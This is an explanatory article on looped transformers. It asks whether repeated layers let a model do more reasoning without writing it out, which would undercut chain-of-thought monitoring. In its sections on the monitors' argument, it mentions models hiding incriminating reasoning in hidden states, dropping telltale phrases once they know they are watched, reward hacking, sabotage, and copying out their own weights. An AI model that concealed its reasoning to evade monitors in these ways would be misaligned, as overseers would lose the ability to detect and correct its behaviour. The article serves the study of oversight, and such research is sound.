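# Looped and recurrent-depth transformers: deeper networks or a new kind of computation?

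## Looped transformers and the limit that chain-of-thought monitors rely on

Transformers, the neural networks behind nearly all of today's leading language models, normally apply each of their layers once per token (a word or part of a word). A looped transformer applies the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. Researchers have experimented with looped versions since at least 2018, some to save parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and others to let a network use more computation on some inputs than on others.

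Looped transformers matter for AI safety because of chain-of-thought monitoring. Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and an automated monitor can read it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. Part of the case for relying on such monitors is that an ordinary transformer can do only a limited number of steps of work before it has to write something down. Looping lets it do more steps before then. The issue became urgent in 2026, when an unconfirmed press report described OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as a looped model.

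### How an ordinary transformer produces a token

The network first turns each token of the input into a vector, a list of numbers that also encodes the token's position in the text. Each position keeps its own vector, called the hidden state, and the layers update it one after another. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) notes that GPT-3 has 96 layers and that the hidden state in large models can contain tens of thousands of numbers.

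Each layer does two jobs. Attention brings in information from other positions, and then a small feed-forward network works on each position by itself. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, spell this out in a form that comes, with $h_i^{(l)}$ for the hidden state at position $i$ after $l$ layers, to

$$h_i^{(l+0.5)} = h_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{ATTN}^{(l)}\big(h_1^{(l)},\dots,h_i^{(l)}\big)$$

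$$h_i^{(l+1)} = h_i^{(l+0.5)} + \mathrm{FF}^{(l)}\big(h_i^{(l+0.5)}\big)$$

The attention term uses only positions 1 to $i$, and every term on the right-hand side comes from lower in the stack than the result on the left. Information therefore moves up through the layers and forward through the text, but never down to a lower layer.

At every position, an attention layer computes a query, a key and a value vector from the hidden state. It scores how well the query at position $i$ matches each of the keys at positions 1 to $i$, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted sum of the values to the hidden state at $i$.

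The keys and values of earlier positions stay the same as the text grows, so the software stores them in the key-value cache. *TokenGate* (2026) divides the work into prefill, in which the network processes the whole input and fills the cache, and decoding, in which it produces one token per step and adds that token's keys and values. According to *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026), the cache carries no information beyond the hidden states themselves, and each entry belongs to one layer. What layer 30 stored at an earlier position is available at later positions to layer 30 and, through its output, to the layers above, but never to layer 2. The cache therefore does not free the network from limits on unwritten thought.

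After the last layer, an output layer turns the final position's hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software samples one token, appends it to the text, and runs the network again. Each run, from input to next token, is called a forward pass. The sampled token is the only information from that final hidden state that reaches the first layer in the next pass.

Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, illustrate this limit with a story about Fred, who takes a day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. They draw on work by Lepori and colleagues, who found that in Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, the word "bank" stayed ambiguous in the early layers and took on the meaning "river bank" only deep in the network. In Mozer and colleagues' diagram, the meaning settles at the sixth block, so blocks one to five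 cannot use it at any later position. When asked in 2025 whether Fred would find an ATM at this bank, Gemini 2.5 Flash replied that he very likely would. (Newer models make this mistake much less often.) If Gemini had written "river bank" before it answered, even its first layer could have used that fact.

### Serial and parallel work

How much this wiring matters depends on whether the task is parallel or serial. Adding eight numbers is parallel work. It takes seven additions, but with enough processors it takes only three rounds, adding four pairs at once, then two pairs of subtotals, then the last pair. Adding n numbers this way takes log₂ n rounds, rounded up, and *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) uses the same count for a sum. Finding the value of w in a program with the lines w = j, j = k and k = 2 is serial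 work if done by the obvious method, which is to look up w and find j, then look up j and find k, then look up k. Each lookup needs the result of the one before, so extra processors don't speed up this method.

Transformers handle parallel work well because attention weighs all earlier positions at once, but serial work requires successive layers. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) traced this serial work in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* They trained a 12-layer transformer on 17-line programs with chains of up to four assignments and other chains as distractors. It got over 99.9% of unseen programs right in a single forward pass. To locate the work, they replaced one internal value at a time with the value it would have had if the chain ended in a different number, and checked whether the answer changed to match. Attention heads (the separate units of an attention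 layer) in layers 6 and 7 handled the first hop, heads in layers 7, 8 and 9 handled the next two, and heads in layer 11 carried the result to the answer position. The network did not always follow the chain through successive layers this way. When the number was on the first line of the program, it often used a shortcut learned earlier in training and copied the number straight to the end.

An older experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (2022), accuracy on variable assignment depended on the length of the longest dependency chain and hardly at all on the number of operations in the program.

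A transformer doesn't need a separate layer for every hop. The layer that links w to k can also move every other variable one link further, so the next layer can jump two links at a time. *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking* (2024) gives the minimum for a chain of length d as log₂(d + 1) attention layers, rounded up. That is two layers for the program above and ten for a chain of a thousand, so variable chains are only mildly serial.

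Some problems appear to require many steps done in order. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, many blanks can be filled independently, while in a hard one each blank depends on the others. The paper's formal example is Rule 110, a row of cells that evolves by eight local rules, where finding the state at row N in general requires computing the rows before it. This claim rests on an unproven but widely believed assumption in complexity theory. Liu and colleagues reserve "inherently serial" for problems that cannot be solved even when depth grows as a power of log n, where n is the input size. Li and colleagues use the phrase more loosely, for problems that no fixed depth can solve at every input length, such as tracking a long sequence of shuffles of five objects. Both results concern the general case. Liu and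 colleagues concede that a parallel method may solve most instances that come up in practice, or give a good enough approximate answer, so a limit on a model's serial steps may not show what it cannot do in practice.

Li and colleagues observe that without a chain of thought, a transformer's depth limits the number of serial steps it can take, and that writing out T steps raises the possible number to T. They tested this by training transformers on four tasks. Modular addition is parallel, and one layer is enough for its simplest case, telling odd from even. They class the other three tasks as serial: composing permutations, repeated squaring and evaluating a logic circuit. Transformers that answered these directly either needed great depth or failed, but with a chain of thought, quite shallow networks solved all three.

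### What a loop changes

The other way to get more serial steps is to run the layers again. Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, write (k ⊗ L) for a block of k layers applied L times. If f is the function that the block computes, the looped network computes f(f(…f(x)…)), with L copies of f. L is the loop count, and k times L is the effective depth, the number of layers that the hidden state goes through. Using the same parameters at several depths goes by the name of weight tying. One configuration that Saunshi and colleagues trained to add lists of three-digit numbers, (2 ⊗ 6), sits between two ordinary networks that serve as its yardsticks:

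| Network | Layers stored | Layers applied per forward pass |
|---|---|---|
| (2 ⊗ 1), ordinary | 2 | 2 |
| (2 ⊗ 6), looped | 2 | 12 |
| (12 ⊗ 1), ordinary | 12 | 12 |

A looped network stores only as many weights as a small network but does as much computation as a large one. It normally needs as much cache as the large one too, because the hidden states differ from one round to the next and each round needs its own keys and values. Many designs put a few ordinary layers before and after the looped block. The designer can fix the loop count in advance or let the network set it at run time, for each input or even each token.

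There are two ways to draw such a network. The compact drawing has an arrow from the top of the block back to the bottom, so the output of a late layer returns to an early layer with no token in between. The unrolled drawing is a chain of twelve layers in which the third is a copy of the first, the fourth a copy of the second, and so on, and every arrow points up or to the right as before. Both drawings describe the same arithmetic, but how alarming the design looks to someone who monitors chains of thought depends a good deal on which drawing they have in mind.

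### The monitors' argument

In July 2025, about forty researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and other organizations made the case for monitoring models' chains of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) gives two reasons why this may work. Models tend to think out loud even on tasks that don't require it, and on hard enough tasks they have to. Only the second reason depends on the model's architecture.

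The argument's first premise is that in an ordinary transformer, information gets from a late layer back to an early one only through a written token. This is the strongest part of the argument because anyone can check it against the layer equations, and it holds whatever the model has learned, even if it has learned to conceal information.

A chain of dependent steps too long for one forward pass must therefore go through the text at some point. Korbak and colleagues compare the text to working memory, where a reasoner stores intermediate results to build on them. They don't quantify "too long", but Brown-Cohen and colleagues later proposed a measure called opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest run of computation between readable points.

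The last step, that reading the text catches the reasoning, depends on two conditions that the architecture doesn't guarantee. First, people have to be able to understand the text. Korbak and colleagues think that by default they can, because models learn from human writing to use words roughly as humans do, but they allow that a model could come to use tokens with meanings nobody can decode. Second, the dangerous behaviour has to be hard enough to require long reasoning. They think this is likely for many of the worst cases, such as sabotage or a model copying its own weights out of a company's servers, but call it an open question in general.

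If all of that holds, the argument establishes a limit on how much serial reasoning a model can do without writing it down. It does not show that the text is faithful, meaning that it gives the model's actual reasons. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the text might contain only the harmless-looking part of the reasoning while the incriminating part stays in the hidden states. This is easy to imagine, since a plan may take pages to work out while its motive takes only a step or two, which fits well within a single forward pass.

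Propensity fills some of this gap in practice. Models that exploited flaws in their training rewards have often written things like "Let's hack" in their reasoning. But Korbak and colleagues do not know how much of the monitors' track record comes from necessity and how much from propensity, and a model that learns it is being monitored might stop writing such things. The researchers also warn about heavier reinforcement learning that pulls the text away from plain English, training that rewards the text for looking good, and indirect pressures of the same kind. All of these can make the text less reliable without any change to the architecture. New architectures are the only danger they list that threatens the first premise.

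Under that heading they cite both a recurrent-depth model by Geiping and colleagues, which is a looped transformer, and a method by Hao and colleagues that uses the final hidden state at one position, instead of a token, as the input at the next. Hao and colleagues' method therefore sends the vector from the top of the network to the bottom without writing a token, which is a downward route however the network is drawn. A looped transformer keeps the vector at the same position and returns it to the start of the block for another pass, for as many rounds as the loop count allows.

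Much of the theory on whether a loop adds only depth or a new kind of computation depends on whether the loop count is fixed or can grow with the problem. Mozer and colleagues hold that a network looped in depth is still limited by its depth, however large the designer makes it. Liu and colleagues list repeated layers alongside chain of thought among the methods that can solve inherently serial problems. These positions are compatible if the first assumes a fixed loop count and the second lets the count grow with the problem. The narrower question for chain-of-thought monitors is which change breaks the first premise. It could be looping itself, a loop count with no ceiling, or a hidden state that passes from one token to the next without becoming text.

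## Running a block a fixed number of times compared with adding layers

When the designer fixes the loop count in advance, looping gives a transformer no kind of computation that extra layers couldn't also give it. The argument is short. Take a block of two layers, A and B, and loop it three times, which makes (2 ⊗ 3). The hidden state goes through A, B, A, B, A and B, and then the output layer turns it into a prediction. Now build an ordinary six-layer network and copy A's weights into layers 1, 3 and 5 and B's weights into layers 2, 4 and 6. For an input x, both networks compute

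$$\mathrm{Output}\Big(B\big(A(B(A(B(A(x)))))\big)\Big)$$

For any input, the two networks produce the same hidden states, cache entries and probabilities. They differ only in how many copies of the weights are stored in memory.

The same is true for any block and any fixed loop count. A (k ⊗ L) network computes exactly the same function as a kL-layer network with repeated weights, which is an ordinary transformer because the definition doesn't require layers to differ. So if no transformer with kL layers can do a task, a (k ⊗ L) network can't either.

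The first premise of the monitors' argument also holds. In the example, the third round of A is layer 5 of the unrolled network. As in any ordinary network, that layer's result can reach the first round only through a written token. Looping the block three times raises the number of layers that can run in sequence before the network outputs a token from two to six, but adding four more layers would do the same.

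The argument also covers the many looped models that are more complicated than f(f(f(x))). Some designs feed the output of the first few layers back in at the start of every round. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) found in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* that their looped model failed to train without this. When the loop is unrolled, these inputs become long connections from an early layer to each copy of the block. In *Gated Recurrent Transformers*, Hegazy, Alanwar and Elhoushi (2026) add a small gate that sets how much of each number in the old hidden state to keep after each round. Unrolling turns the gates into small extra layers between the copies.

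In *LoopCoder-v2*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained coding models in which each token's second round starts from its own embedding plus the previous token's first-round hidden state. With R rounds of a k-layer block, no chain of computation can go through more than kR layers before the output, just as in an ordinary network of that depth. This limit holds even though the design looks like the worrying case, in which a hidden state passes from one token to the next without becoming text, because the state also moves from round one to round two.

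All of this requires a fixed loop count L. If the network sets its loop count at run time with no upper limit, it can't be unrolled into a single ordinary network.

### Turning an ordinary network into a loop

Unrolling shows that a loop can do no more than ordinary networks of the same effective depth. It might be able to do less, because it reuses one set of weights, while an ordinary network has different weights at every layer.

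Saunshi and colleagues prove that it can, if the block is wide enough. Their Theorem 5.2 starts from an ordinary network with L layers, at most R of them distinct, whose internal values stay within some bound. For any such network there is a single layer that, looped L times, gives the same output on every input. The looped network also needs a dummy token at the start of its input, and its layer has to be bigger:

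| | Each layer of the original | The single looped layer |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in each hidden state | d | d + R + 2 |
| Units in the feed-forward network | h | about Rh, plus a term that grows at most in proportion to L |
| Attention heads | H | RH |

The wide layer is like all R original layers placed side by side. The extra numbers in the hidden state can record the current round, so that only the layer for that round has any effect.

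For GPT-3, with 96 distinct layers, the hidden state would grow by only 98 numbers. But the looped layer would need 96 times as many attention heads and roughly 96 times as many feed-forward units, so it would store about as many weights as GPT-3. It would also run all of them 96 times, so each forward pass would take nearly 100 times as much arithmetic as GPT-3's unless the software skipped the inactive parts. This construction is impractical, but together with unrolling, the theorem shows that looped and ordinary networks of the same effective depth can compute the same functions if the designer is free to choose the width. The loop doesn't save any depth, since it takes L rounds to replace L layers.

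The block needs much less widening when the task repeats a step. Saunshi and colleagues also give a one-layer block with two attention heads that composes n elements of any finite group, such as n shuffles of five objects, in log₂ n rounds, rounded up, so a thousand shuffles take ten rounds. There are 120 ways to shuffle five objects, and the feed-forward network needs a little over 120², or about 14,400, units. An earlier construction with separate attention weights at every layer needed the same depth, so tying the weights adds no depth here.

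### Whether training finds the same functions

One objection to the unrolling argument is that it concerns what a network could compute with suitable weights, while a real network gets its weights from training. Training could give an ordinary six-layer network the pattern A, B, A, B, A, B, but it almost certainly won't. In a looped network, every adjustment to A applies to all three rounds at once. Training might therefore lead the two networks to quite different functions, even though six ordinary layers could compute either one.

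Saunshi and colleagues tested this first on three artificial tasks. In the first, small transformers learned to add between 2 and 32 three-digit numbers and had to give the total directly, with no chain of thought. The second task is p-hop induction. The network sees 256 letters from a four-letter alphabet, looks back from the last letter to the previous place where the same letter occurs, moves to the letter just after that, and does the same again from there, p times in all. The third consists of symbolic arithmetic problems in which quantities depend on one another, up to four levels deep, with all answers taken modulo 7. The accuracies below are percentages:

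| Task | Separate layers | One layer looped | One layer, one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 32 numbers | (12 ⊗ 1): 100.0 | (1 ⊗ 12): 99.6 | (1 ⊗ 1): 0.0 |
| 32-hop induction | (6 ⊗ 1): 99.6 | (1 ⊗ 6): 99.5 | (1 ⊗ 1): 49.0 |
| Symbolic arithmetic | (8 ⊗ 1): 73.2 | (1 ⊗ 8): 73.2 | (1 ⊗ 1): 24.5 |

Guessing would give 25% on p-hop and about 14% on the arithmetic problems.

On all three tasks, a single looped layer came within half a point of the full stack. The looped adder also got 99.9% on sums of 24 numbers, a length that was not in its training data. Accuracy depended on the total number of layers applied, counting repeats. On the arithmetic problems, the single layer got 24.5% with one loop, 52.3% with two, 69.9% with four and 73.2% with eight. Without loops, two separate layers reached only 38.8% on sums of 32 numbers, and three reached 60.7%.

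These tasks suit loops because repeating a short procedure solves them. Saunshi and colleagues prove that a single layer can solve p-hop in about log₂ p rounds. Predicting ordinary text also requires a lot of stored knowledge, and a network with fewer parameters can store less.

They therefore trained language models on 250 billion tokens of text, with a 24-layer model of a billion parameters as the main yardstick. Perplexity, in the first row below, measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. The other rows are average scores on groups of tests:

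| | (12 ⊗ 1) | (12 ⊗ 2) | (24 ⊗ 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 8.16 | 7.90 | 7.40 |
| Closed-book questions | 8.2 | 9.3 | 11.2 |
| Open-book questions | 26.9 | 30.8 | 33.9 |
| Maths word problems | 26.7 | 34.3 | 29.3 |
| Reasoning primitives | 35.7 | 51.2 | 47.5 |

Running the twelve layers a second time closed about a third of the perplexity gap to the 24-layer model. It closed a similar share of the gap on closed-book questions, which test facts the model has to remember, and a larger share on open-book questions, where the answer is in a passage the model can read. On maths problems and reasoning primitives, the looped model beat the 24-layer model, even though it had half as many layers of weights.

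The objection is therefore right that tied weights change what a model learns. This is especially clear on the reasoning primitives, which are variable-assignment puzzles with at most one link to follow. Twelve layers should be plenty for these, and the looped model has no more depth than the 24-layer model it beats. Its advantage must therefore come from the tying, which seems to favour general procedures over memorised facts. Saunshi and colleagues call this an inductive bias towards reasoning but don't explain why it occurs.

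They also got the same effect without a loop. They trained a 24-layer network in which every layer kept its own weights, but added a penalty for differences between each block of four layers and the next. By the end of training, the matching weights in successive blocks were almost parallel, with a cosine similarity of about 0.98 or higher. This network scored 36.4 on maths problems and 57.2 on reasoning primitives, and its perplexity was about the same as the standard model's. It is still an ordinary transformer, so developers can get the bias that comes with looping by training separate layers to resemble one another.

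The maths result is less consistent than the one on reasoning primitives, where every looped design beat the ordinary 24-layer model. Of the looped designs with an effective depth of 24, only (12 ⊗ 2) clearly beat that model on maths, while (8 ⊗ 3) scored 28.4, (6 ⊗ 4) 29.8 and (4 ⊗ 6) 24.8. A variant that kept separate layers at both ends and looped only the middle scored 28.3, although it stored as many parameters as (12 ⊗ 2) and had better perplexity.

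To see how far the gains continue, Saunshi and colleagues trained a four-layer block with loop counts from 1 to 12, along with ordinary networks of 4 to 48 layers to match. In both series, accuracy roughly followed

$$\text{accuracy} = a \log(\text{effective depth}) + b$$

Under this formula, going from 24 layers to 48 adds as many points as going from 4 to 8, so each further round adds less than the one before. Loops did relatively better on tasks that depend on reasoning. For reasoning primitives, the slope a was 1.19 times as large for loops as for separate layers. The paper compares this curve to the way accuracy rises with longer chains of thought, and proves that loops can in theory simulate those written steps.

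### What a repeat is worth

Whether looping appears better than adding layers depends on what the comparison holds equal. A looped model with as many parameters as an ordinary one is deeper and uses more compute, while one with the same depth and compute has fewer parameters. In an early study of how model performance grows with scale, Kaplan and colleagues found that transformers with shared weights did better than ordinary ones at equal parameters but worse at equal compute, as Hegazy and colleagues recount.

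Schwethelm and colleagues put a number on the loss at equal compute. In their main set of runs, every model applies 20 layers. The first two and last two are separate, and the sixteen in the middle are either all different or consist of eight layers run twice, four run four times or two run eight times. At the same width, the looped models store about 61%, 41% and 31% of the ordinary model's parameters. After 116 training runs at six compute budgets, they fitted the formula

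$$\text{loss} = E + P\,\big(N_{\text{once}} + L^{\varphi} N_{\text{loop}}\big)^{-\alpha} + Q\,T^{-\beta}$$

Here N_once counts the parameters the network uses once per forward pass, N_loop counts those inside the loop, L is the loop count and T is the number of training tokens. The other letters, apart from φ, are constants that describe how fast loss falls with more parameters or data. The exponent φ measures how much repeating a block helps: at φ = 0 the repeats would not help at all, while at φ = 1 running a block four times would be as good as having four different blocks.

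They found φ = 0.46, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.53, so four rounds of a block are worth about 1.9 different blocks, and eight rounds about 2.6. In their example, a looped model with 410 million parameters and four rounds predicts text as well as an ordinary model with 580 million, but takes as much compute to train as an ordinary model with one billion.

At equal compute, the looped models' loss was higher by 0.03 to 0.06 nats with two rounds, 0.05 to 0.08 with four and 0.09 to 0.12 with eight. An increase of 0.05 nats corresponds to about 5% higher perplexity. The gap did not close in a much larger pair of models trained with about twenty times the compute of the biggest earlier runs. These results fit fairly well with the perplexities Saunshi and colleagues reported, which imply a gap of about 0.065 nats for (12 ⊗ 2) and 0.054 for the design that loops only the middle layers.

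The two groups disagree about reasoning. Schwethelm and colleagues tested their models on maths word problems and reasoning primitives, using many of the same tests as the earlier study, and found no consistent advantage for either kind of model. They retrained the best model at each loop count from three random starting points, and on these tasks the differences between loop counts were no larger than the differences between retrainings. Looping did hurt closed-book knowledge, as in the earlier study.

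The studies may disagree for several reasons. The billion-parameter models in the earlier study took roughly seventy times as much compute as the largest runs in Schwethelm and colleagues' main set, and reasoning differences may appear only at that scale. The groups also used different training text and scored the tests differently, one by accuracy and the other by the probability the model gave to the right answer. Schwethelm and colleagues also kept separate layers at both ends, and models with that arrangement lost the maths advantage in the earlier study. They regard the link between φ and reasoning as unresolved, and the claim that loops beat layers at reasoning looks much less secure than the claim that loops can match layers on tasks like addition.

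φ can be misleading for chain-of-thought monitoring. It measures how well a model predicts web text, which depends heavily on stored knowledge, rather than how many steps the model can take in sequence. Each repeat of a block adds as much serial depth as the same number of new layers would, as the single layer that added 32 numbers shows. A developer could find that a fourth round improves prediction too little to justify the compute, even though running the block four times quadruples its serial depth.

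φ also depends on how the looped model is trained and designed. To save compute, developers often send training corrections back through only the last few rounds. When Schwethelm and colleagues did this, φ fell to 0.38, although overall loss improved because the saved compute allowed training on more data. Giving the loop two parallel hidden states to mix between rounds raised φ to 0.65. With that change, the two-round model matched or beat the ordinary one at some budgets.

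Hegazy and colleagues built a gated network that stores three layers and matches a 12-layer version of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, with about the same compute. At two larger sizes, the gated networks had losses 0.05 and 0.06 nats higher than their ordinary counterparts, though the middle-sized one overtook its counterpart when both trained on twice as much text. With parameters held equal instead of compute, deeper looping cut the loss from 2.84 to 2.76.

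Comparing models with equal parameter counts favors looping because it leaves out the extra compute and memory needed when people use the model. Schwethelm and colleagues calculate that running all sixteen middle layers eight times would bring the effective depth to 132 and multiply both the compute and the cache memory per token by more than six. A chip with 80 gigabytes of memory could then serve 16 long conversations at once instead of 105. This gives developers a reason to keep loop counts low.

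### Converting a model that already exists

Developers can make a looped model from a pretrained one instead of training it from scratch. McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*, converted three ordinary models of about a billion parameters each. In the 22-layer TinyLlama, they kept the first four layers as an opening section, dropped the next six, looped the next eight and kept the last four as a closing section. They then trained the model further, varying the number of loops from step to step and raising the average over time.

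The fact that this works supports the view that looping a block and adding layers are closely related. Every layer in an ordinary transformer reads from and adds to the same running hidden state, so the output of a late layer is in a form that an earlier one can use. Starting from an existing model also helped a great deal. McLeish and colleagues estimated that a loop started from random weights would need at least 950 billion tokens of training to catch up with one made from Llama layers.

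The looped models and the parent models they were converted from got the same additional training text in the same order. The looped models needed more compute to get through that text, but once the training budget was large enough, they did better than their parents at equal training compute on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The parents levelled off while the looped models kept improving.

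In a later experiment with a broader mix of text, the converted TinyLlama scored 51.2% on GSM8K with 32 rounds, compared with 45.2% for its parent. With one round it scored only 26.5%. On the harder MATH benchmark it scored 14.2%, no better than the 14.4% its parent reached with a shorter training schedule. It matched or slightly beat its parent on most general tests, but only after a period of training on ordinary web text to repair the damage from removing layers.

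The looped model in that comparison applied 264 layers (32 rounds of eight, plus eight outside the loop), twelve times as many as TinyLlama. The extra depth added six percentage points on GSM8K and almost nothing on MATH. Even so, a small ordinary model was converted into one that applies hundreds of layers in series per token, using far less training text than the original required.

### When more rounds do harm

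The largest of these experiments gave the least clear-cut result. Yang and colleagues trained four models, each with seven billion parameters, on the same 18 trillion tokens of text and code. The models used one, two, three and four loops, so each extra loop added compute and depth but no parameters.

| Loop count | SWE-bench Verified | LiveCodeBench | Average of ten benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
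| 1 | 43.0 | 27.4 | 38.0 |
| 2 | 64.4 | 35.4 | 46.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 28.6 | 36.9 |
| 4 | 22.4 | 24.5 | 34.3 |

SWE-bench Verified tests models on fixing real software bugs, and LiveCodeBench tests them on programming problems. A second round improved results on almost every test. A third round undid most of those gains, and the three-round model did much worse at fixing bugs than the model with no loop.

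This is poor evidence against looping in general, because these models don't use a plain loop. They start each later round from the neighbouring token's hidden state, so that the rounds can run in parallel and save time. Yang and colleagues blame this offset for the decline. They say it does about the same harm at every round, while the benefit of another round shrinks quickly after the second.

That may be right, but they have no matching models with plain loops to test it against. They report that the harm from the offset is 30 to 45 times the gain from each extra round, but they measure the harm as a distance between hidden states and the gain as a change in output probabilities, so the ratio means little. The design's caching could also be responsible. To save memory, every later round uses the first round's cache and gets up-to-date results only from the most recent 64 tokens. A third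 round therefore can't directly read what the second round computed for tokens further back, as an ordinary layer could.

The two-round model still benefited from writing out its reasoning. When Yang and colleagues trained it to do so before answering, its LiveCodeBench score rose from 35.4 to 62.3, more than three times the gain from adding the second round.

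## How loops can stand in for written reasoning steps

Writing a chain of thought is already a kind of loop, because each run of the model reads the token that the previous run wrote. A looped transformer keeps such intermediate results in its hidden states instead. Saunshi and colleagues prove that, for a chain of thought of any given length, some slightly larger looped transformer can reproduce it and reach the same final token without writing anything in between.

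Their Theorem 5.4 starts from an ordinary transformer with k layers that always picks the most probable next token. Fix an input length n and a number of written steps m. Then there is a looped transformer such that, for every input v₁ to vₙ,

$$\mathrm{TF}_{\theta}^{\,m}(v_1,\dots,v_n)=\mathrm{TF}_{\theta',\,m}(v_1,\dots,v_n,\underbrace{\#,\dots,\#}_{m})$$

The left-hand side is the token that the original model, with weights θ, writes at step m. On the right, the looped model, with weights θ′, starts from the same input followed by m copies of a dummy token #, and runs its block m times. The block has k + c layers, where c does not depend on the length of the input or the chain, so the looped model is ((k + c) ⊗ m). It also needs a constant number of extra attention heads, and its hidden states grow in proportion to the logarithm of n + m.

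### One round for each written step

In each round, the looped model first runs the original k layers on all positions at once. These layers produce the hidden state that the original model would use to predict the next token at each position. The extra layers then turn these predictions into input for the next round.

When a model writes a token, its output layer picks the token and its input layer turns it back into a vector. The looped model does both inside the block it repeats. A few feed-forward layers compare the scores of all the tokens in the vocabulary, select the highest-scoring one and replace the hidden state with its vector. This discards everything else in the hidden state, just as writing a token does.

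An attention head then moves every result one place to the right, because a prediction from position i belongs at position i + 1. Each position holds its own number and its left neighbour's number in binary. The head uses the left neighbour's number as the query and a position's own number as the key, so each query matches exactly one position.

Finally, a gate limits which positions change. Every position also holds a counter, which equals n + r in round r and goes up by one each round. If x is what position i held at the start of the round and y is what the attention head has just delivered, the gate computes

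$$x_{\text{new}} = M y + (1-M)\,x, \qquad M = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } i \ge n+r\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Positions before n + r hold the input and the results of earlier rounds, and the gate restores them. Position n + r gets its final token in round r. The positions after it change too, but later rounds overwrite them.

The hidden state grows because of the three binary numbers. If the input and chain total 100,000 tokens, each number has 17 digits, so the hidden state needs 51 extra entries. The hidden states of large models already have thousands of entries.

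### Three steps on a small input

Suppose the original model writes digits, and each new digit is the last digit of the sum of the two before it. Given the input 1 2, it writes 3, 5 and 8 in three forward passes. The looped model starts with the same two digits and three dummy tokens, which count as zero in the sums:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Position 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
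| Start | 1 | 2 | # | # | # |
| After round 1 | 1 | 2 | **3** | 2 | 0 |
| After round 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | **5** | 5 |
| After round 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | **8** |

In round 1 the counter is at 3, so positions 3, 4 and 5 can change. The block adds 1 and 2 at position 2, and the attention head moves the sum to position 3. At the same time, the block adds 2 and 0 at position 3, and the head moves that sum to position 4, which now holds a wrong value.

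In round 2 the counter is at 4, so the gate keeps the 3 unchanged. The block adds 2 and 3 and writes 5 at position 4. It also writes 5 at position 5, which is wrong because it comes from adding 3 to the wrong 2. Round 3 can change only position 5, which becomes 3 + 5 = 8. The output layer reads the last position and returns 8, the same digit that the original model writes at its third step. The output therefore contains one digit instead of three.

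### What the theorem leaves open

The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but it gives no reason to think that training would find them. In this construction, each finished step is the vector of an ordinary token, so anyone with access to the hidden states could read the whole chain. A trained model that reasons in its hidden states might work quite differently, and it need not store its results in a form that is so easy to read.

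The construction also needs one round for each written step. To replace a chain of 1,000 tokens from a 96-layer model, the looped model would have to apply more than 96,000 layers in sequence. McLeish and colleagues' converted TinyLlama, with 32 rounds, applied 264 layers. By this theorem, a model with eight rounds can do the work of eight written steps before it writes. Any fixed loop count therefore raises the limit on unwritten reasoning without removing it.

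The construction has some less obvious drawbacks. The feed-forward layers that select a token compare the vocabulary's tokens in pairs, so their width is about the square of the vocabulary size. For 50,000 tokens, that is 2.5 billion units, which is large even though it doesn't grow with n or m. The hidden state must hold longer position numbers for longer chains, so no single network of this kind covers every length. Each round also processes all n + m positions to settle one of them. The theorem covers only models that always take the most probable token, whereas the software that runs a language model usually samples.

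The waste at the later positions suggests that a better-designed loop could often do more than one written step per round. For example, Saunshi and colleagues' block for composing shuffles needs only ten rounds for a thousand shuffles. A loop can always do one step per round, even when every step depends on the one before.

### Several steps behind each written token

Theorem 5.4 describes a model that writes nothing until it has finished. A looped language model would more likely still write a chain of thought, running several rounds for each token. Zhou and Lu (2026), in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, work out how much shorter that chain can be.

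They show how a looped transformer can imitate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a finite set of internal states and reads and writes symbols on tapes. The number of weights and the precision of the arithmetic depend on the machine being imitated, but not on the length of the input or the number of loops. Saunshi and colleagues' looped transformer, however, has to grow a little with the length of the chain of reasoning steps.

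A Turing machine can stay in one part of its tape or move back and forth, which makes it hard for a transformer to find the symbol it needs. Zhou and Lu therefore use an earlier result by Li and Wang to convert the Turing machine into a queue machine, whose memory is a set of queues. At every step, this machine removes the symbol at the front of each queue and looks up those symbols and its current state in a table. The table gives the next state and one new symbol to add to the back of each queue. Because the queues have fixed lengths, each symbol reaches the front a fixed number of steps after it is added, so an attention head can find it by looking back a fixed distance.

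In Li and Wang's version, the transformer writes one token for each step of the queue machine. Zhou and Lu have each round of the loop carry out one step, so the model writes a token only after L steps. The token records the machine's current state and the newest symbol in each queue.

The cache makes it harder to run several machine steps at one position. Like an ordinary layer, each round can read only the cache entries that the same round stored at earlier positions. This causes no trouble in Li and Wang's version, because each machine step has its own position. But when several steps share a position, a symbol has to be in the cache of the round that will read it.

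Zhou and Lu solve this by making every queue's length one more than a multiple of L. Their example has three rounds and one queue of length seven. If the symbols are numbered in the order in which they join the queue, step 6 uses symbol 0, step 7 uses symbol 1, and so on:

| Position | Steps carried out in rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Symbols read | State written afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6, 7, 8 | 0, 1, 2, all at position 0 | 9 |
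| 3 | 9, 10, 11 | 3, 4, 5, all at position 1 | 12 |
| 4 | 12, 13, 14 | 6, 7, 8, all at position 2 | 15 |

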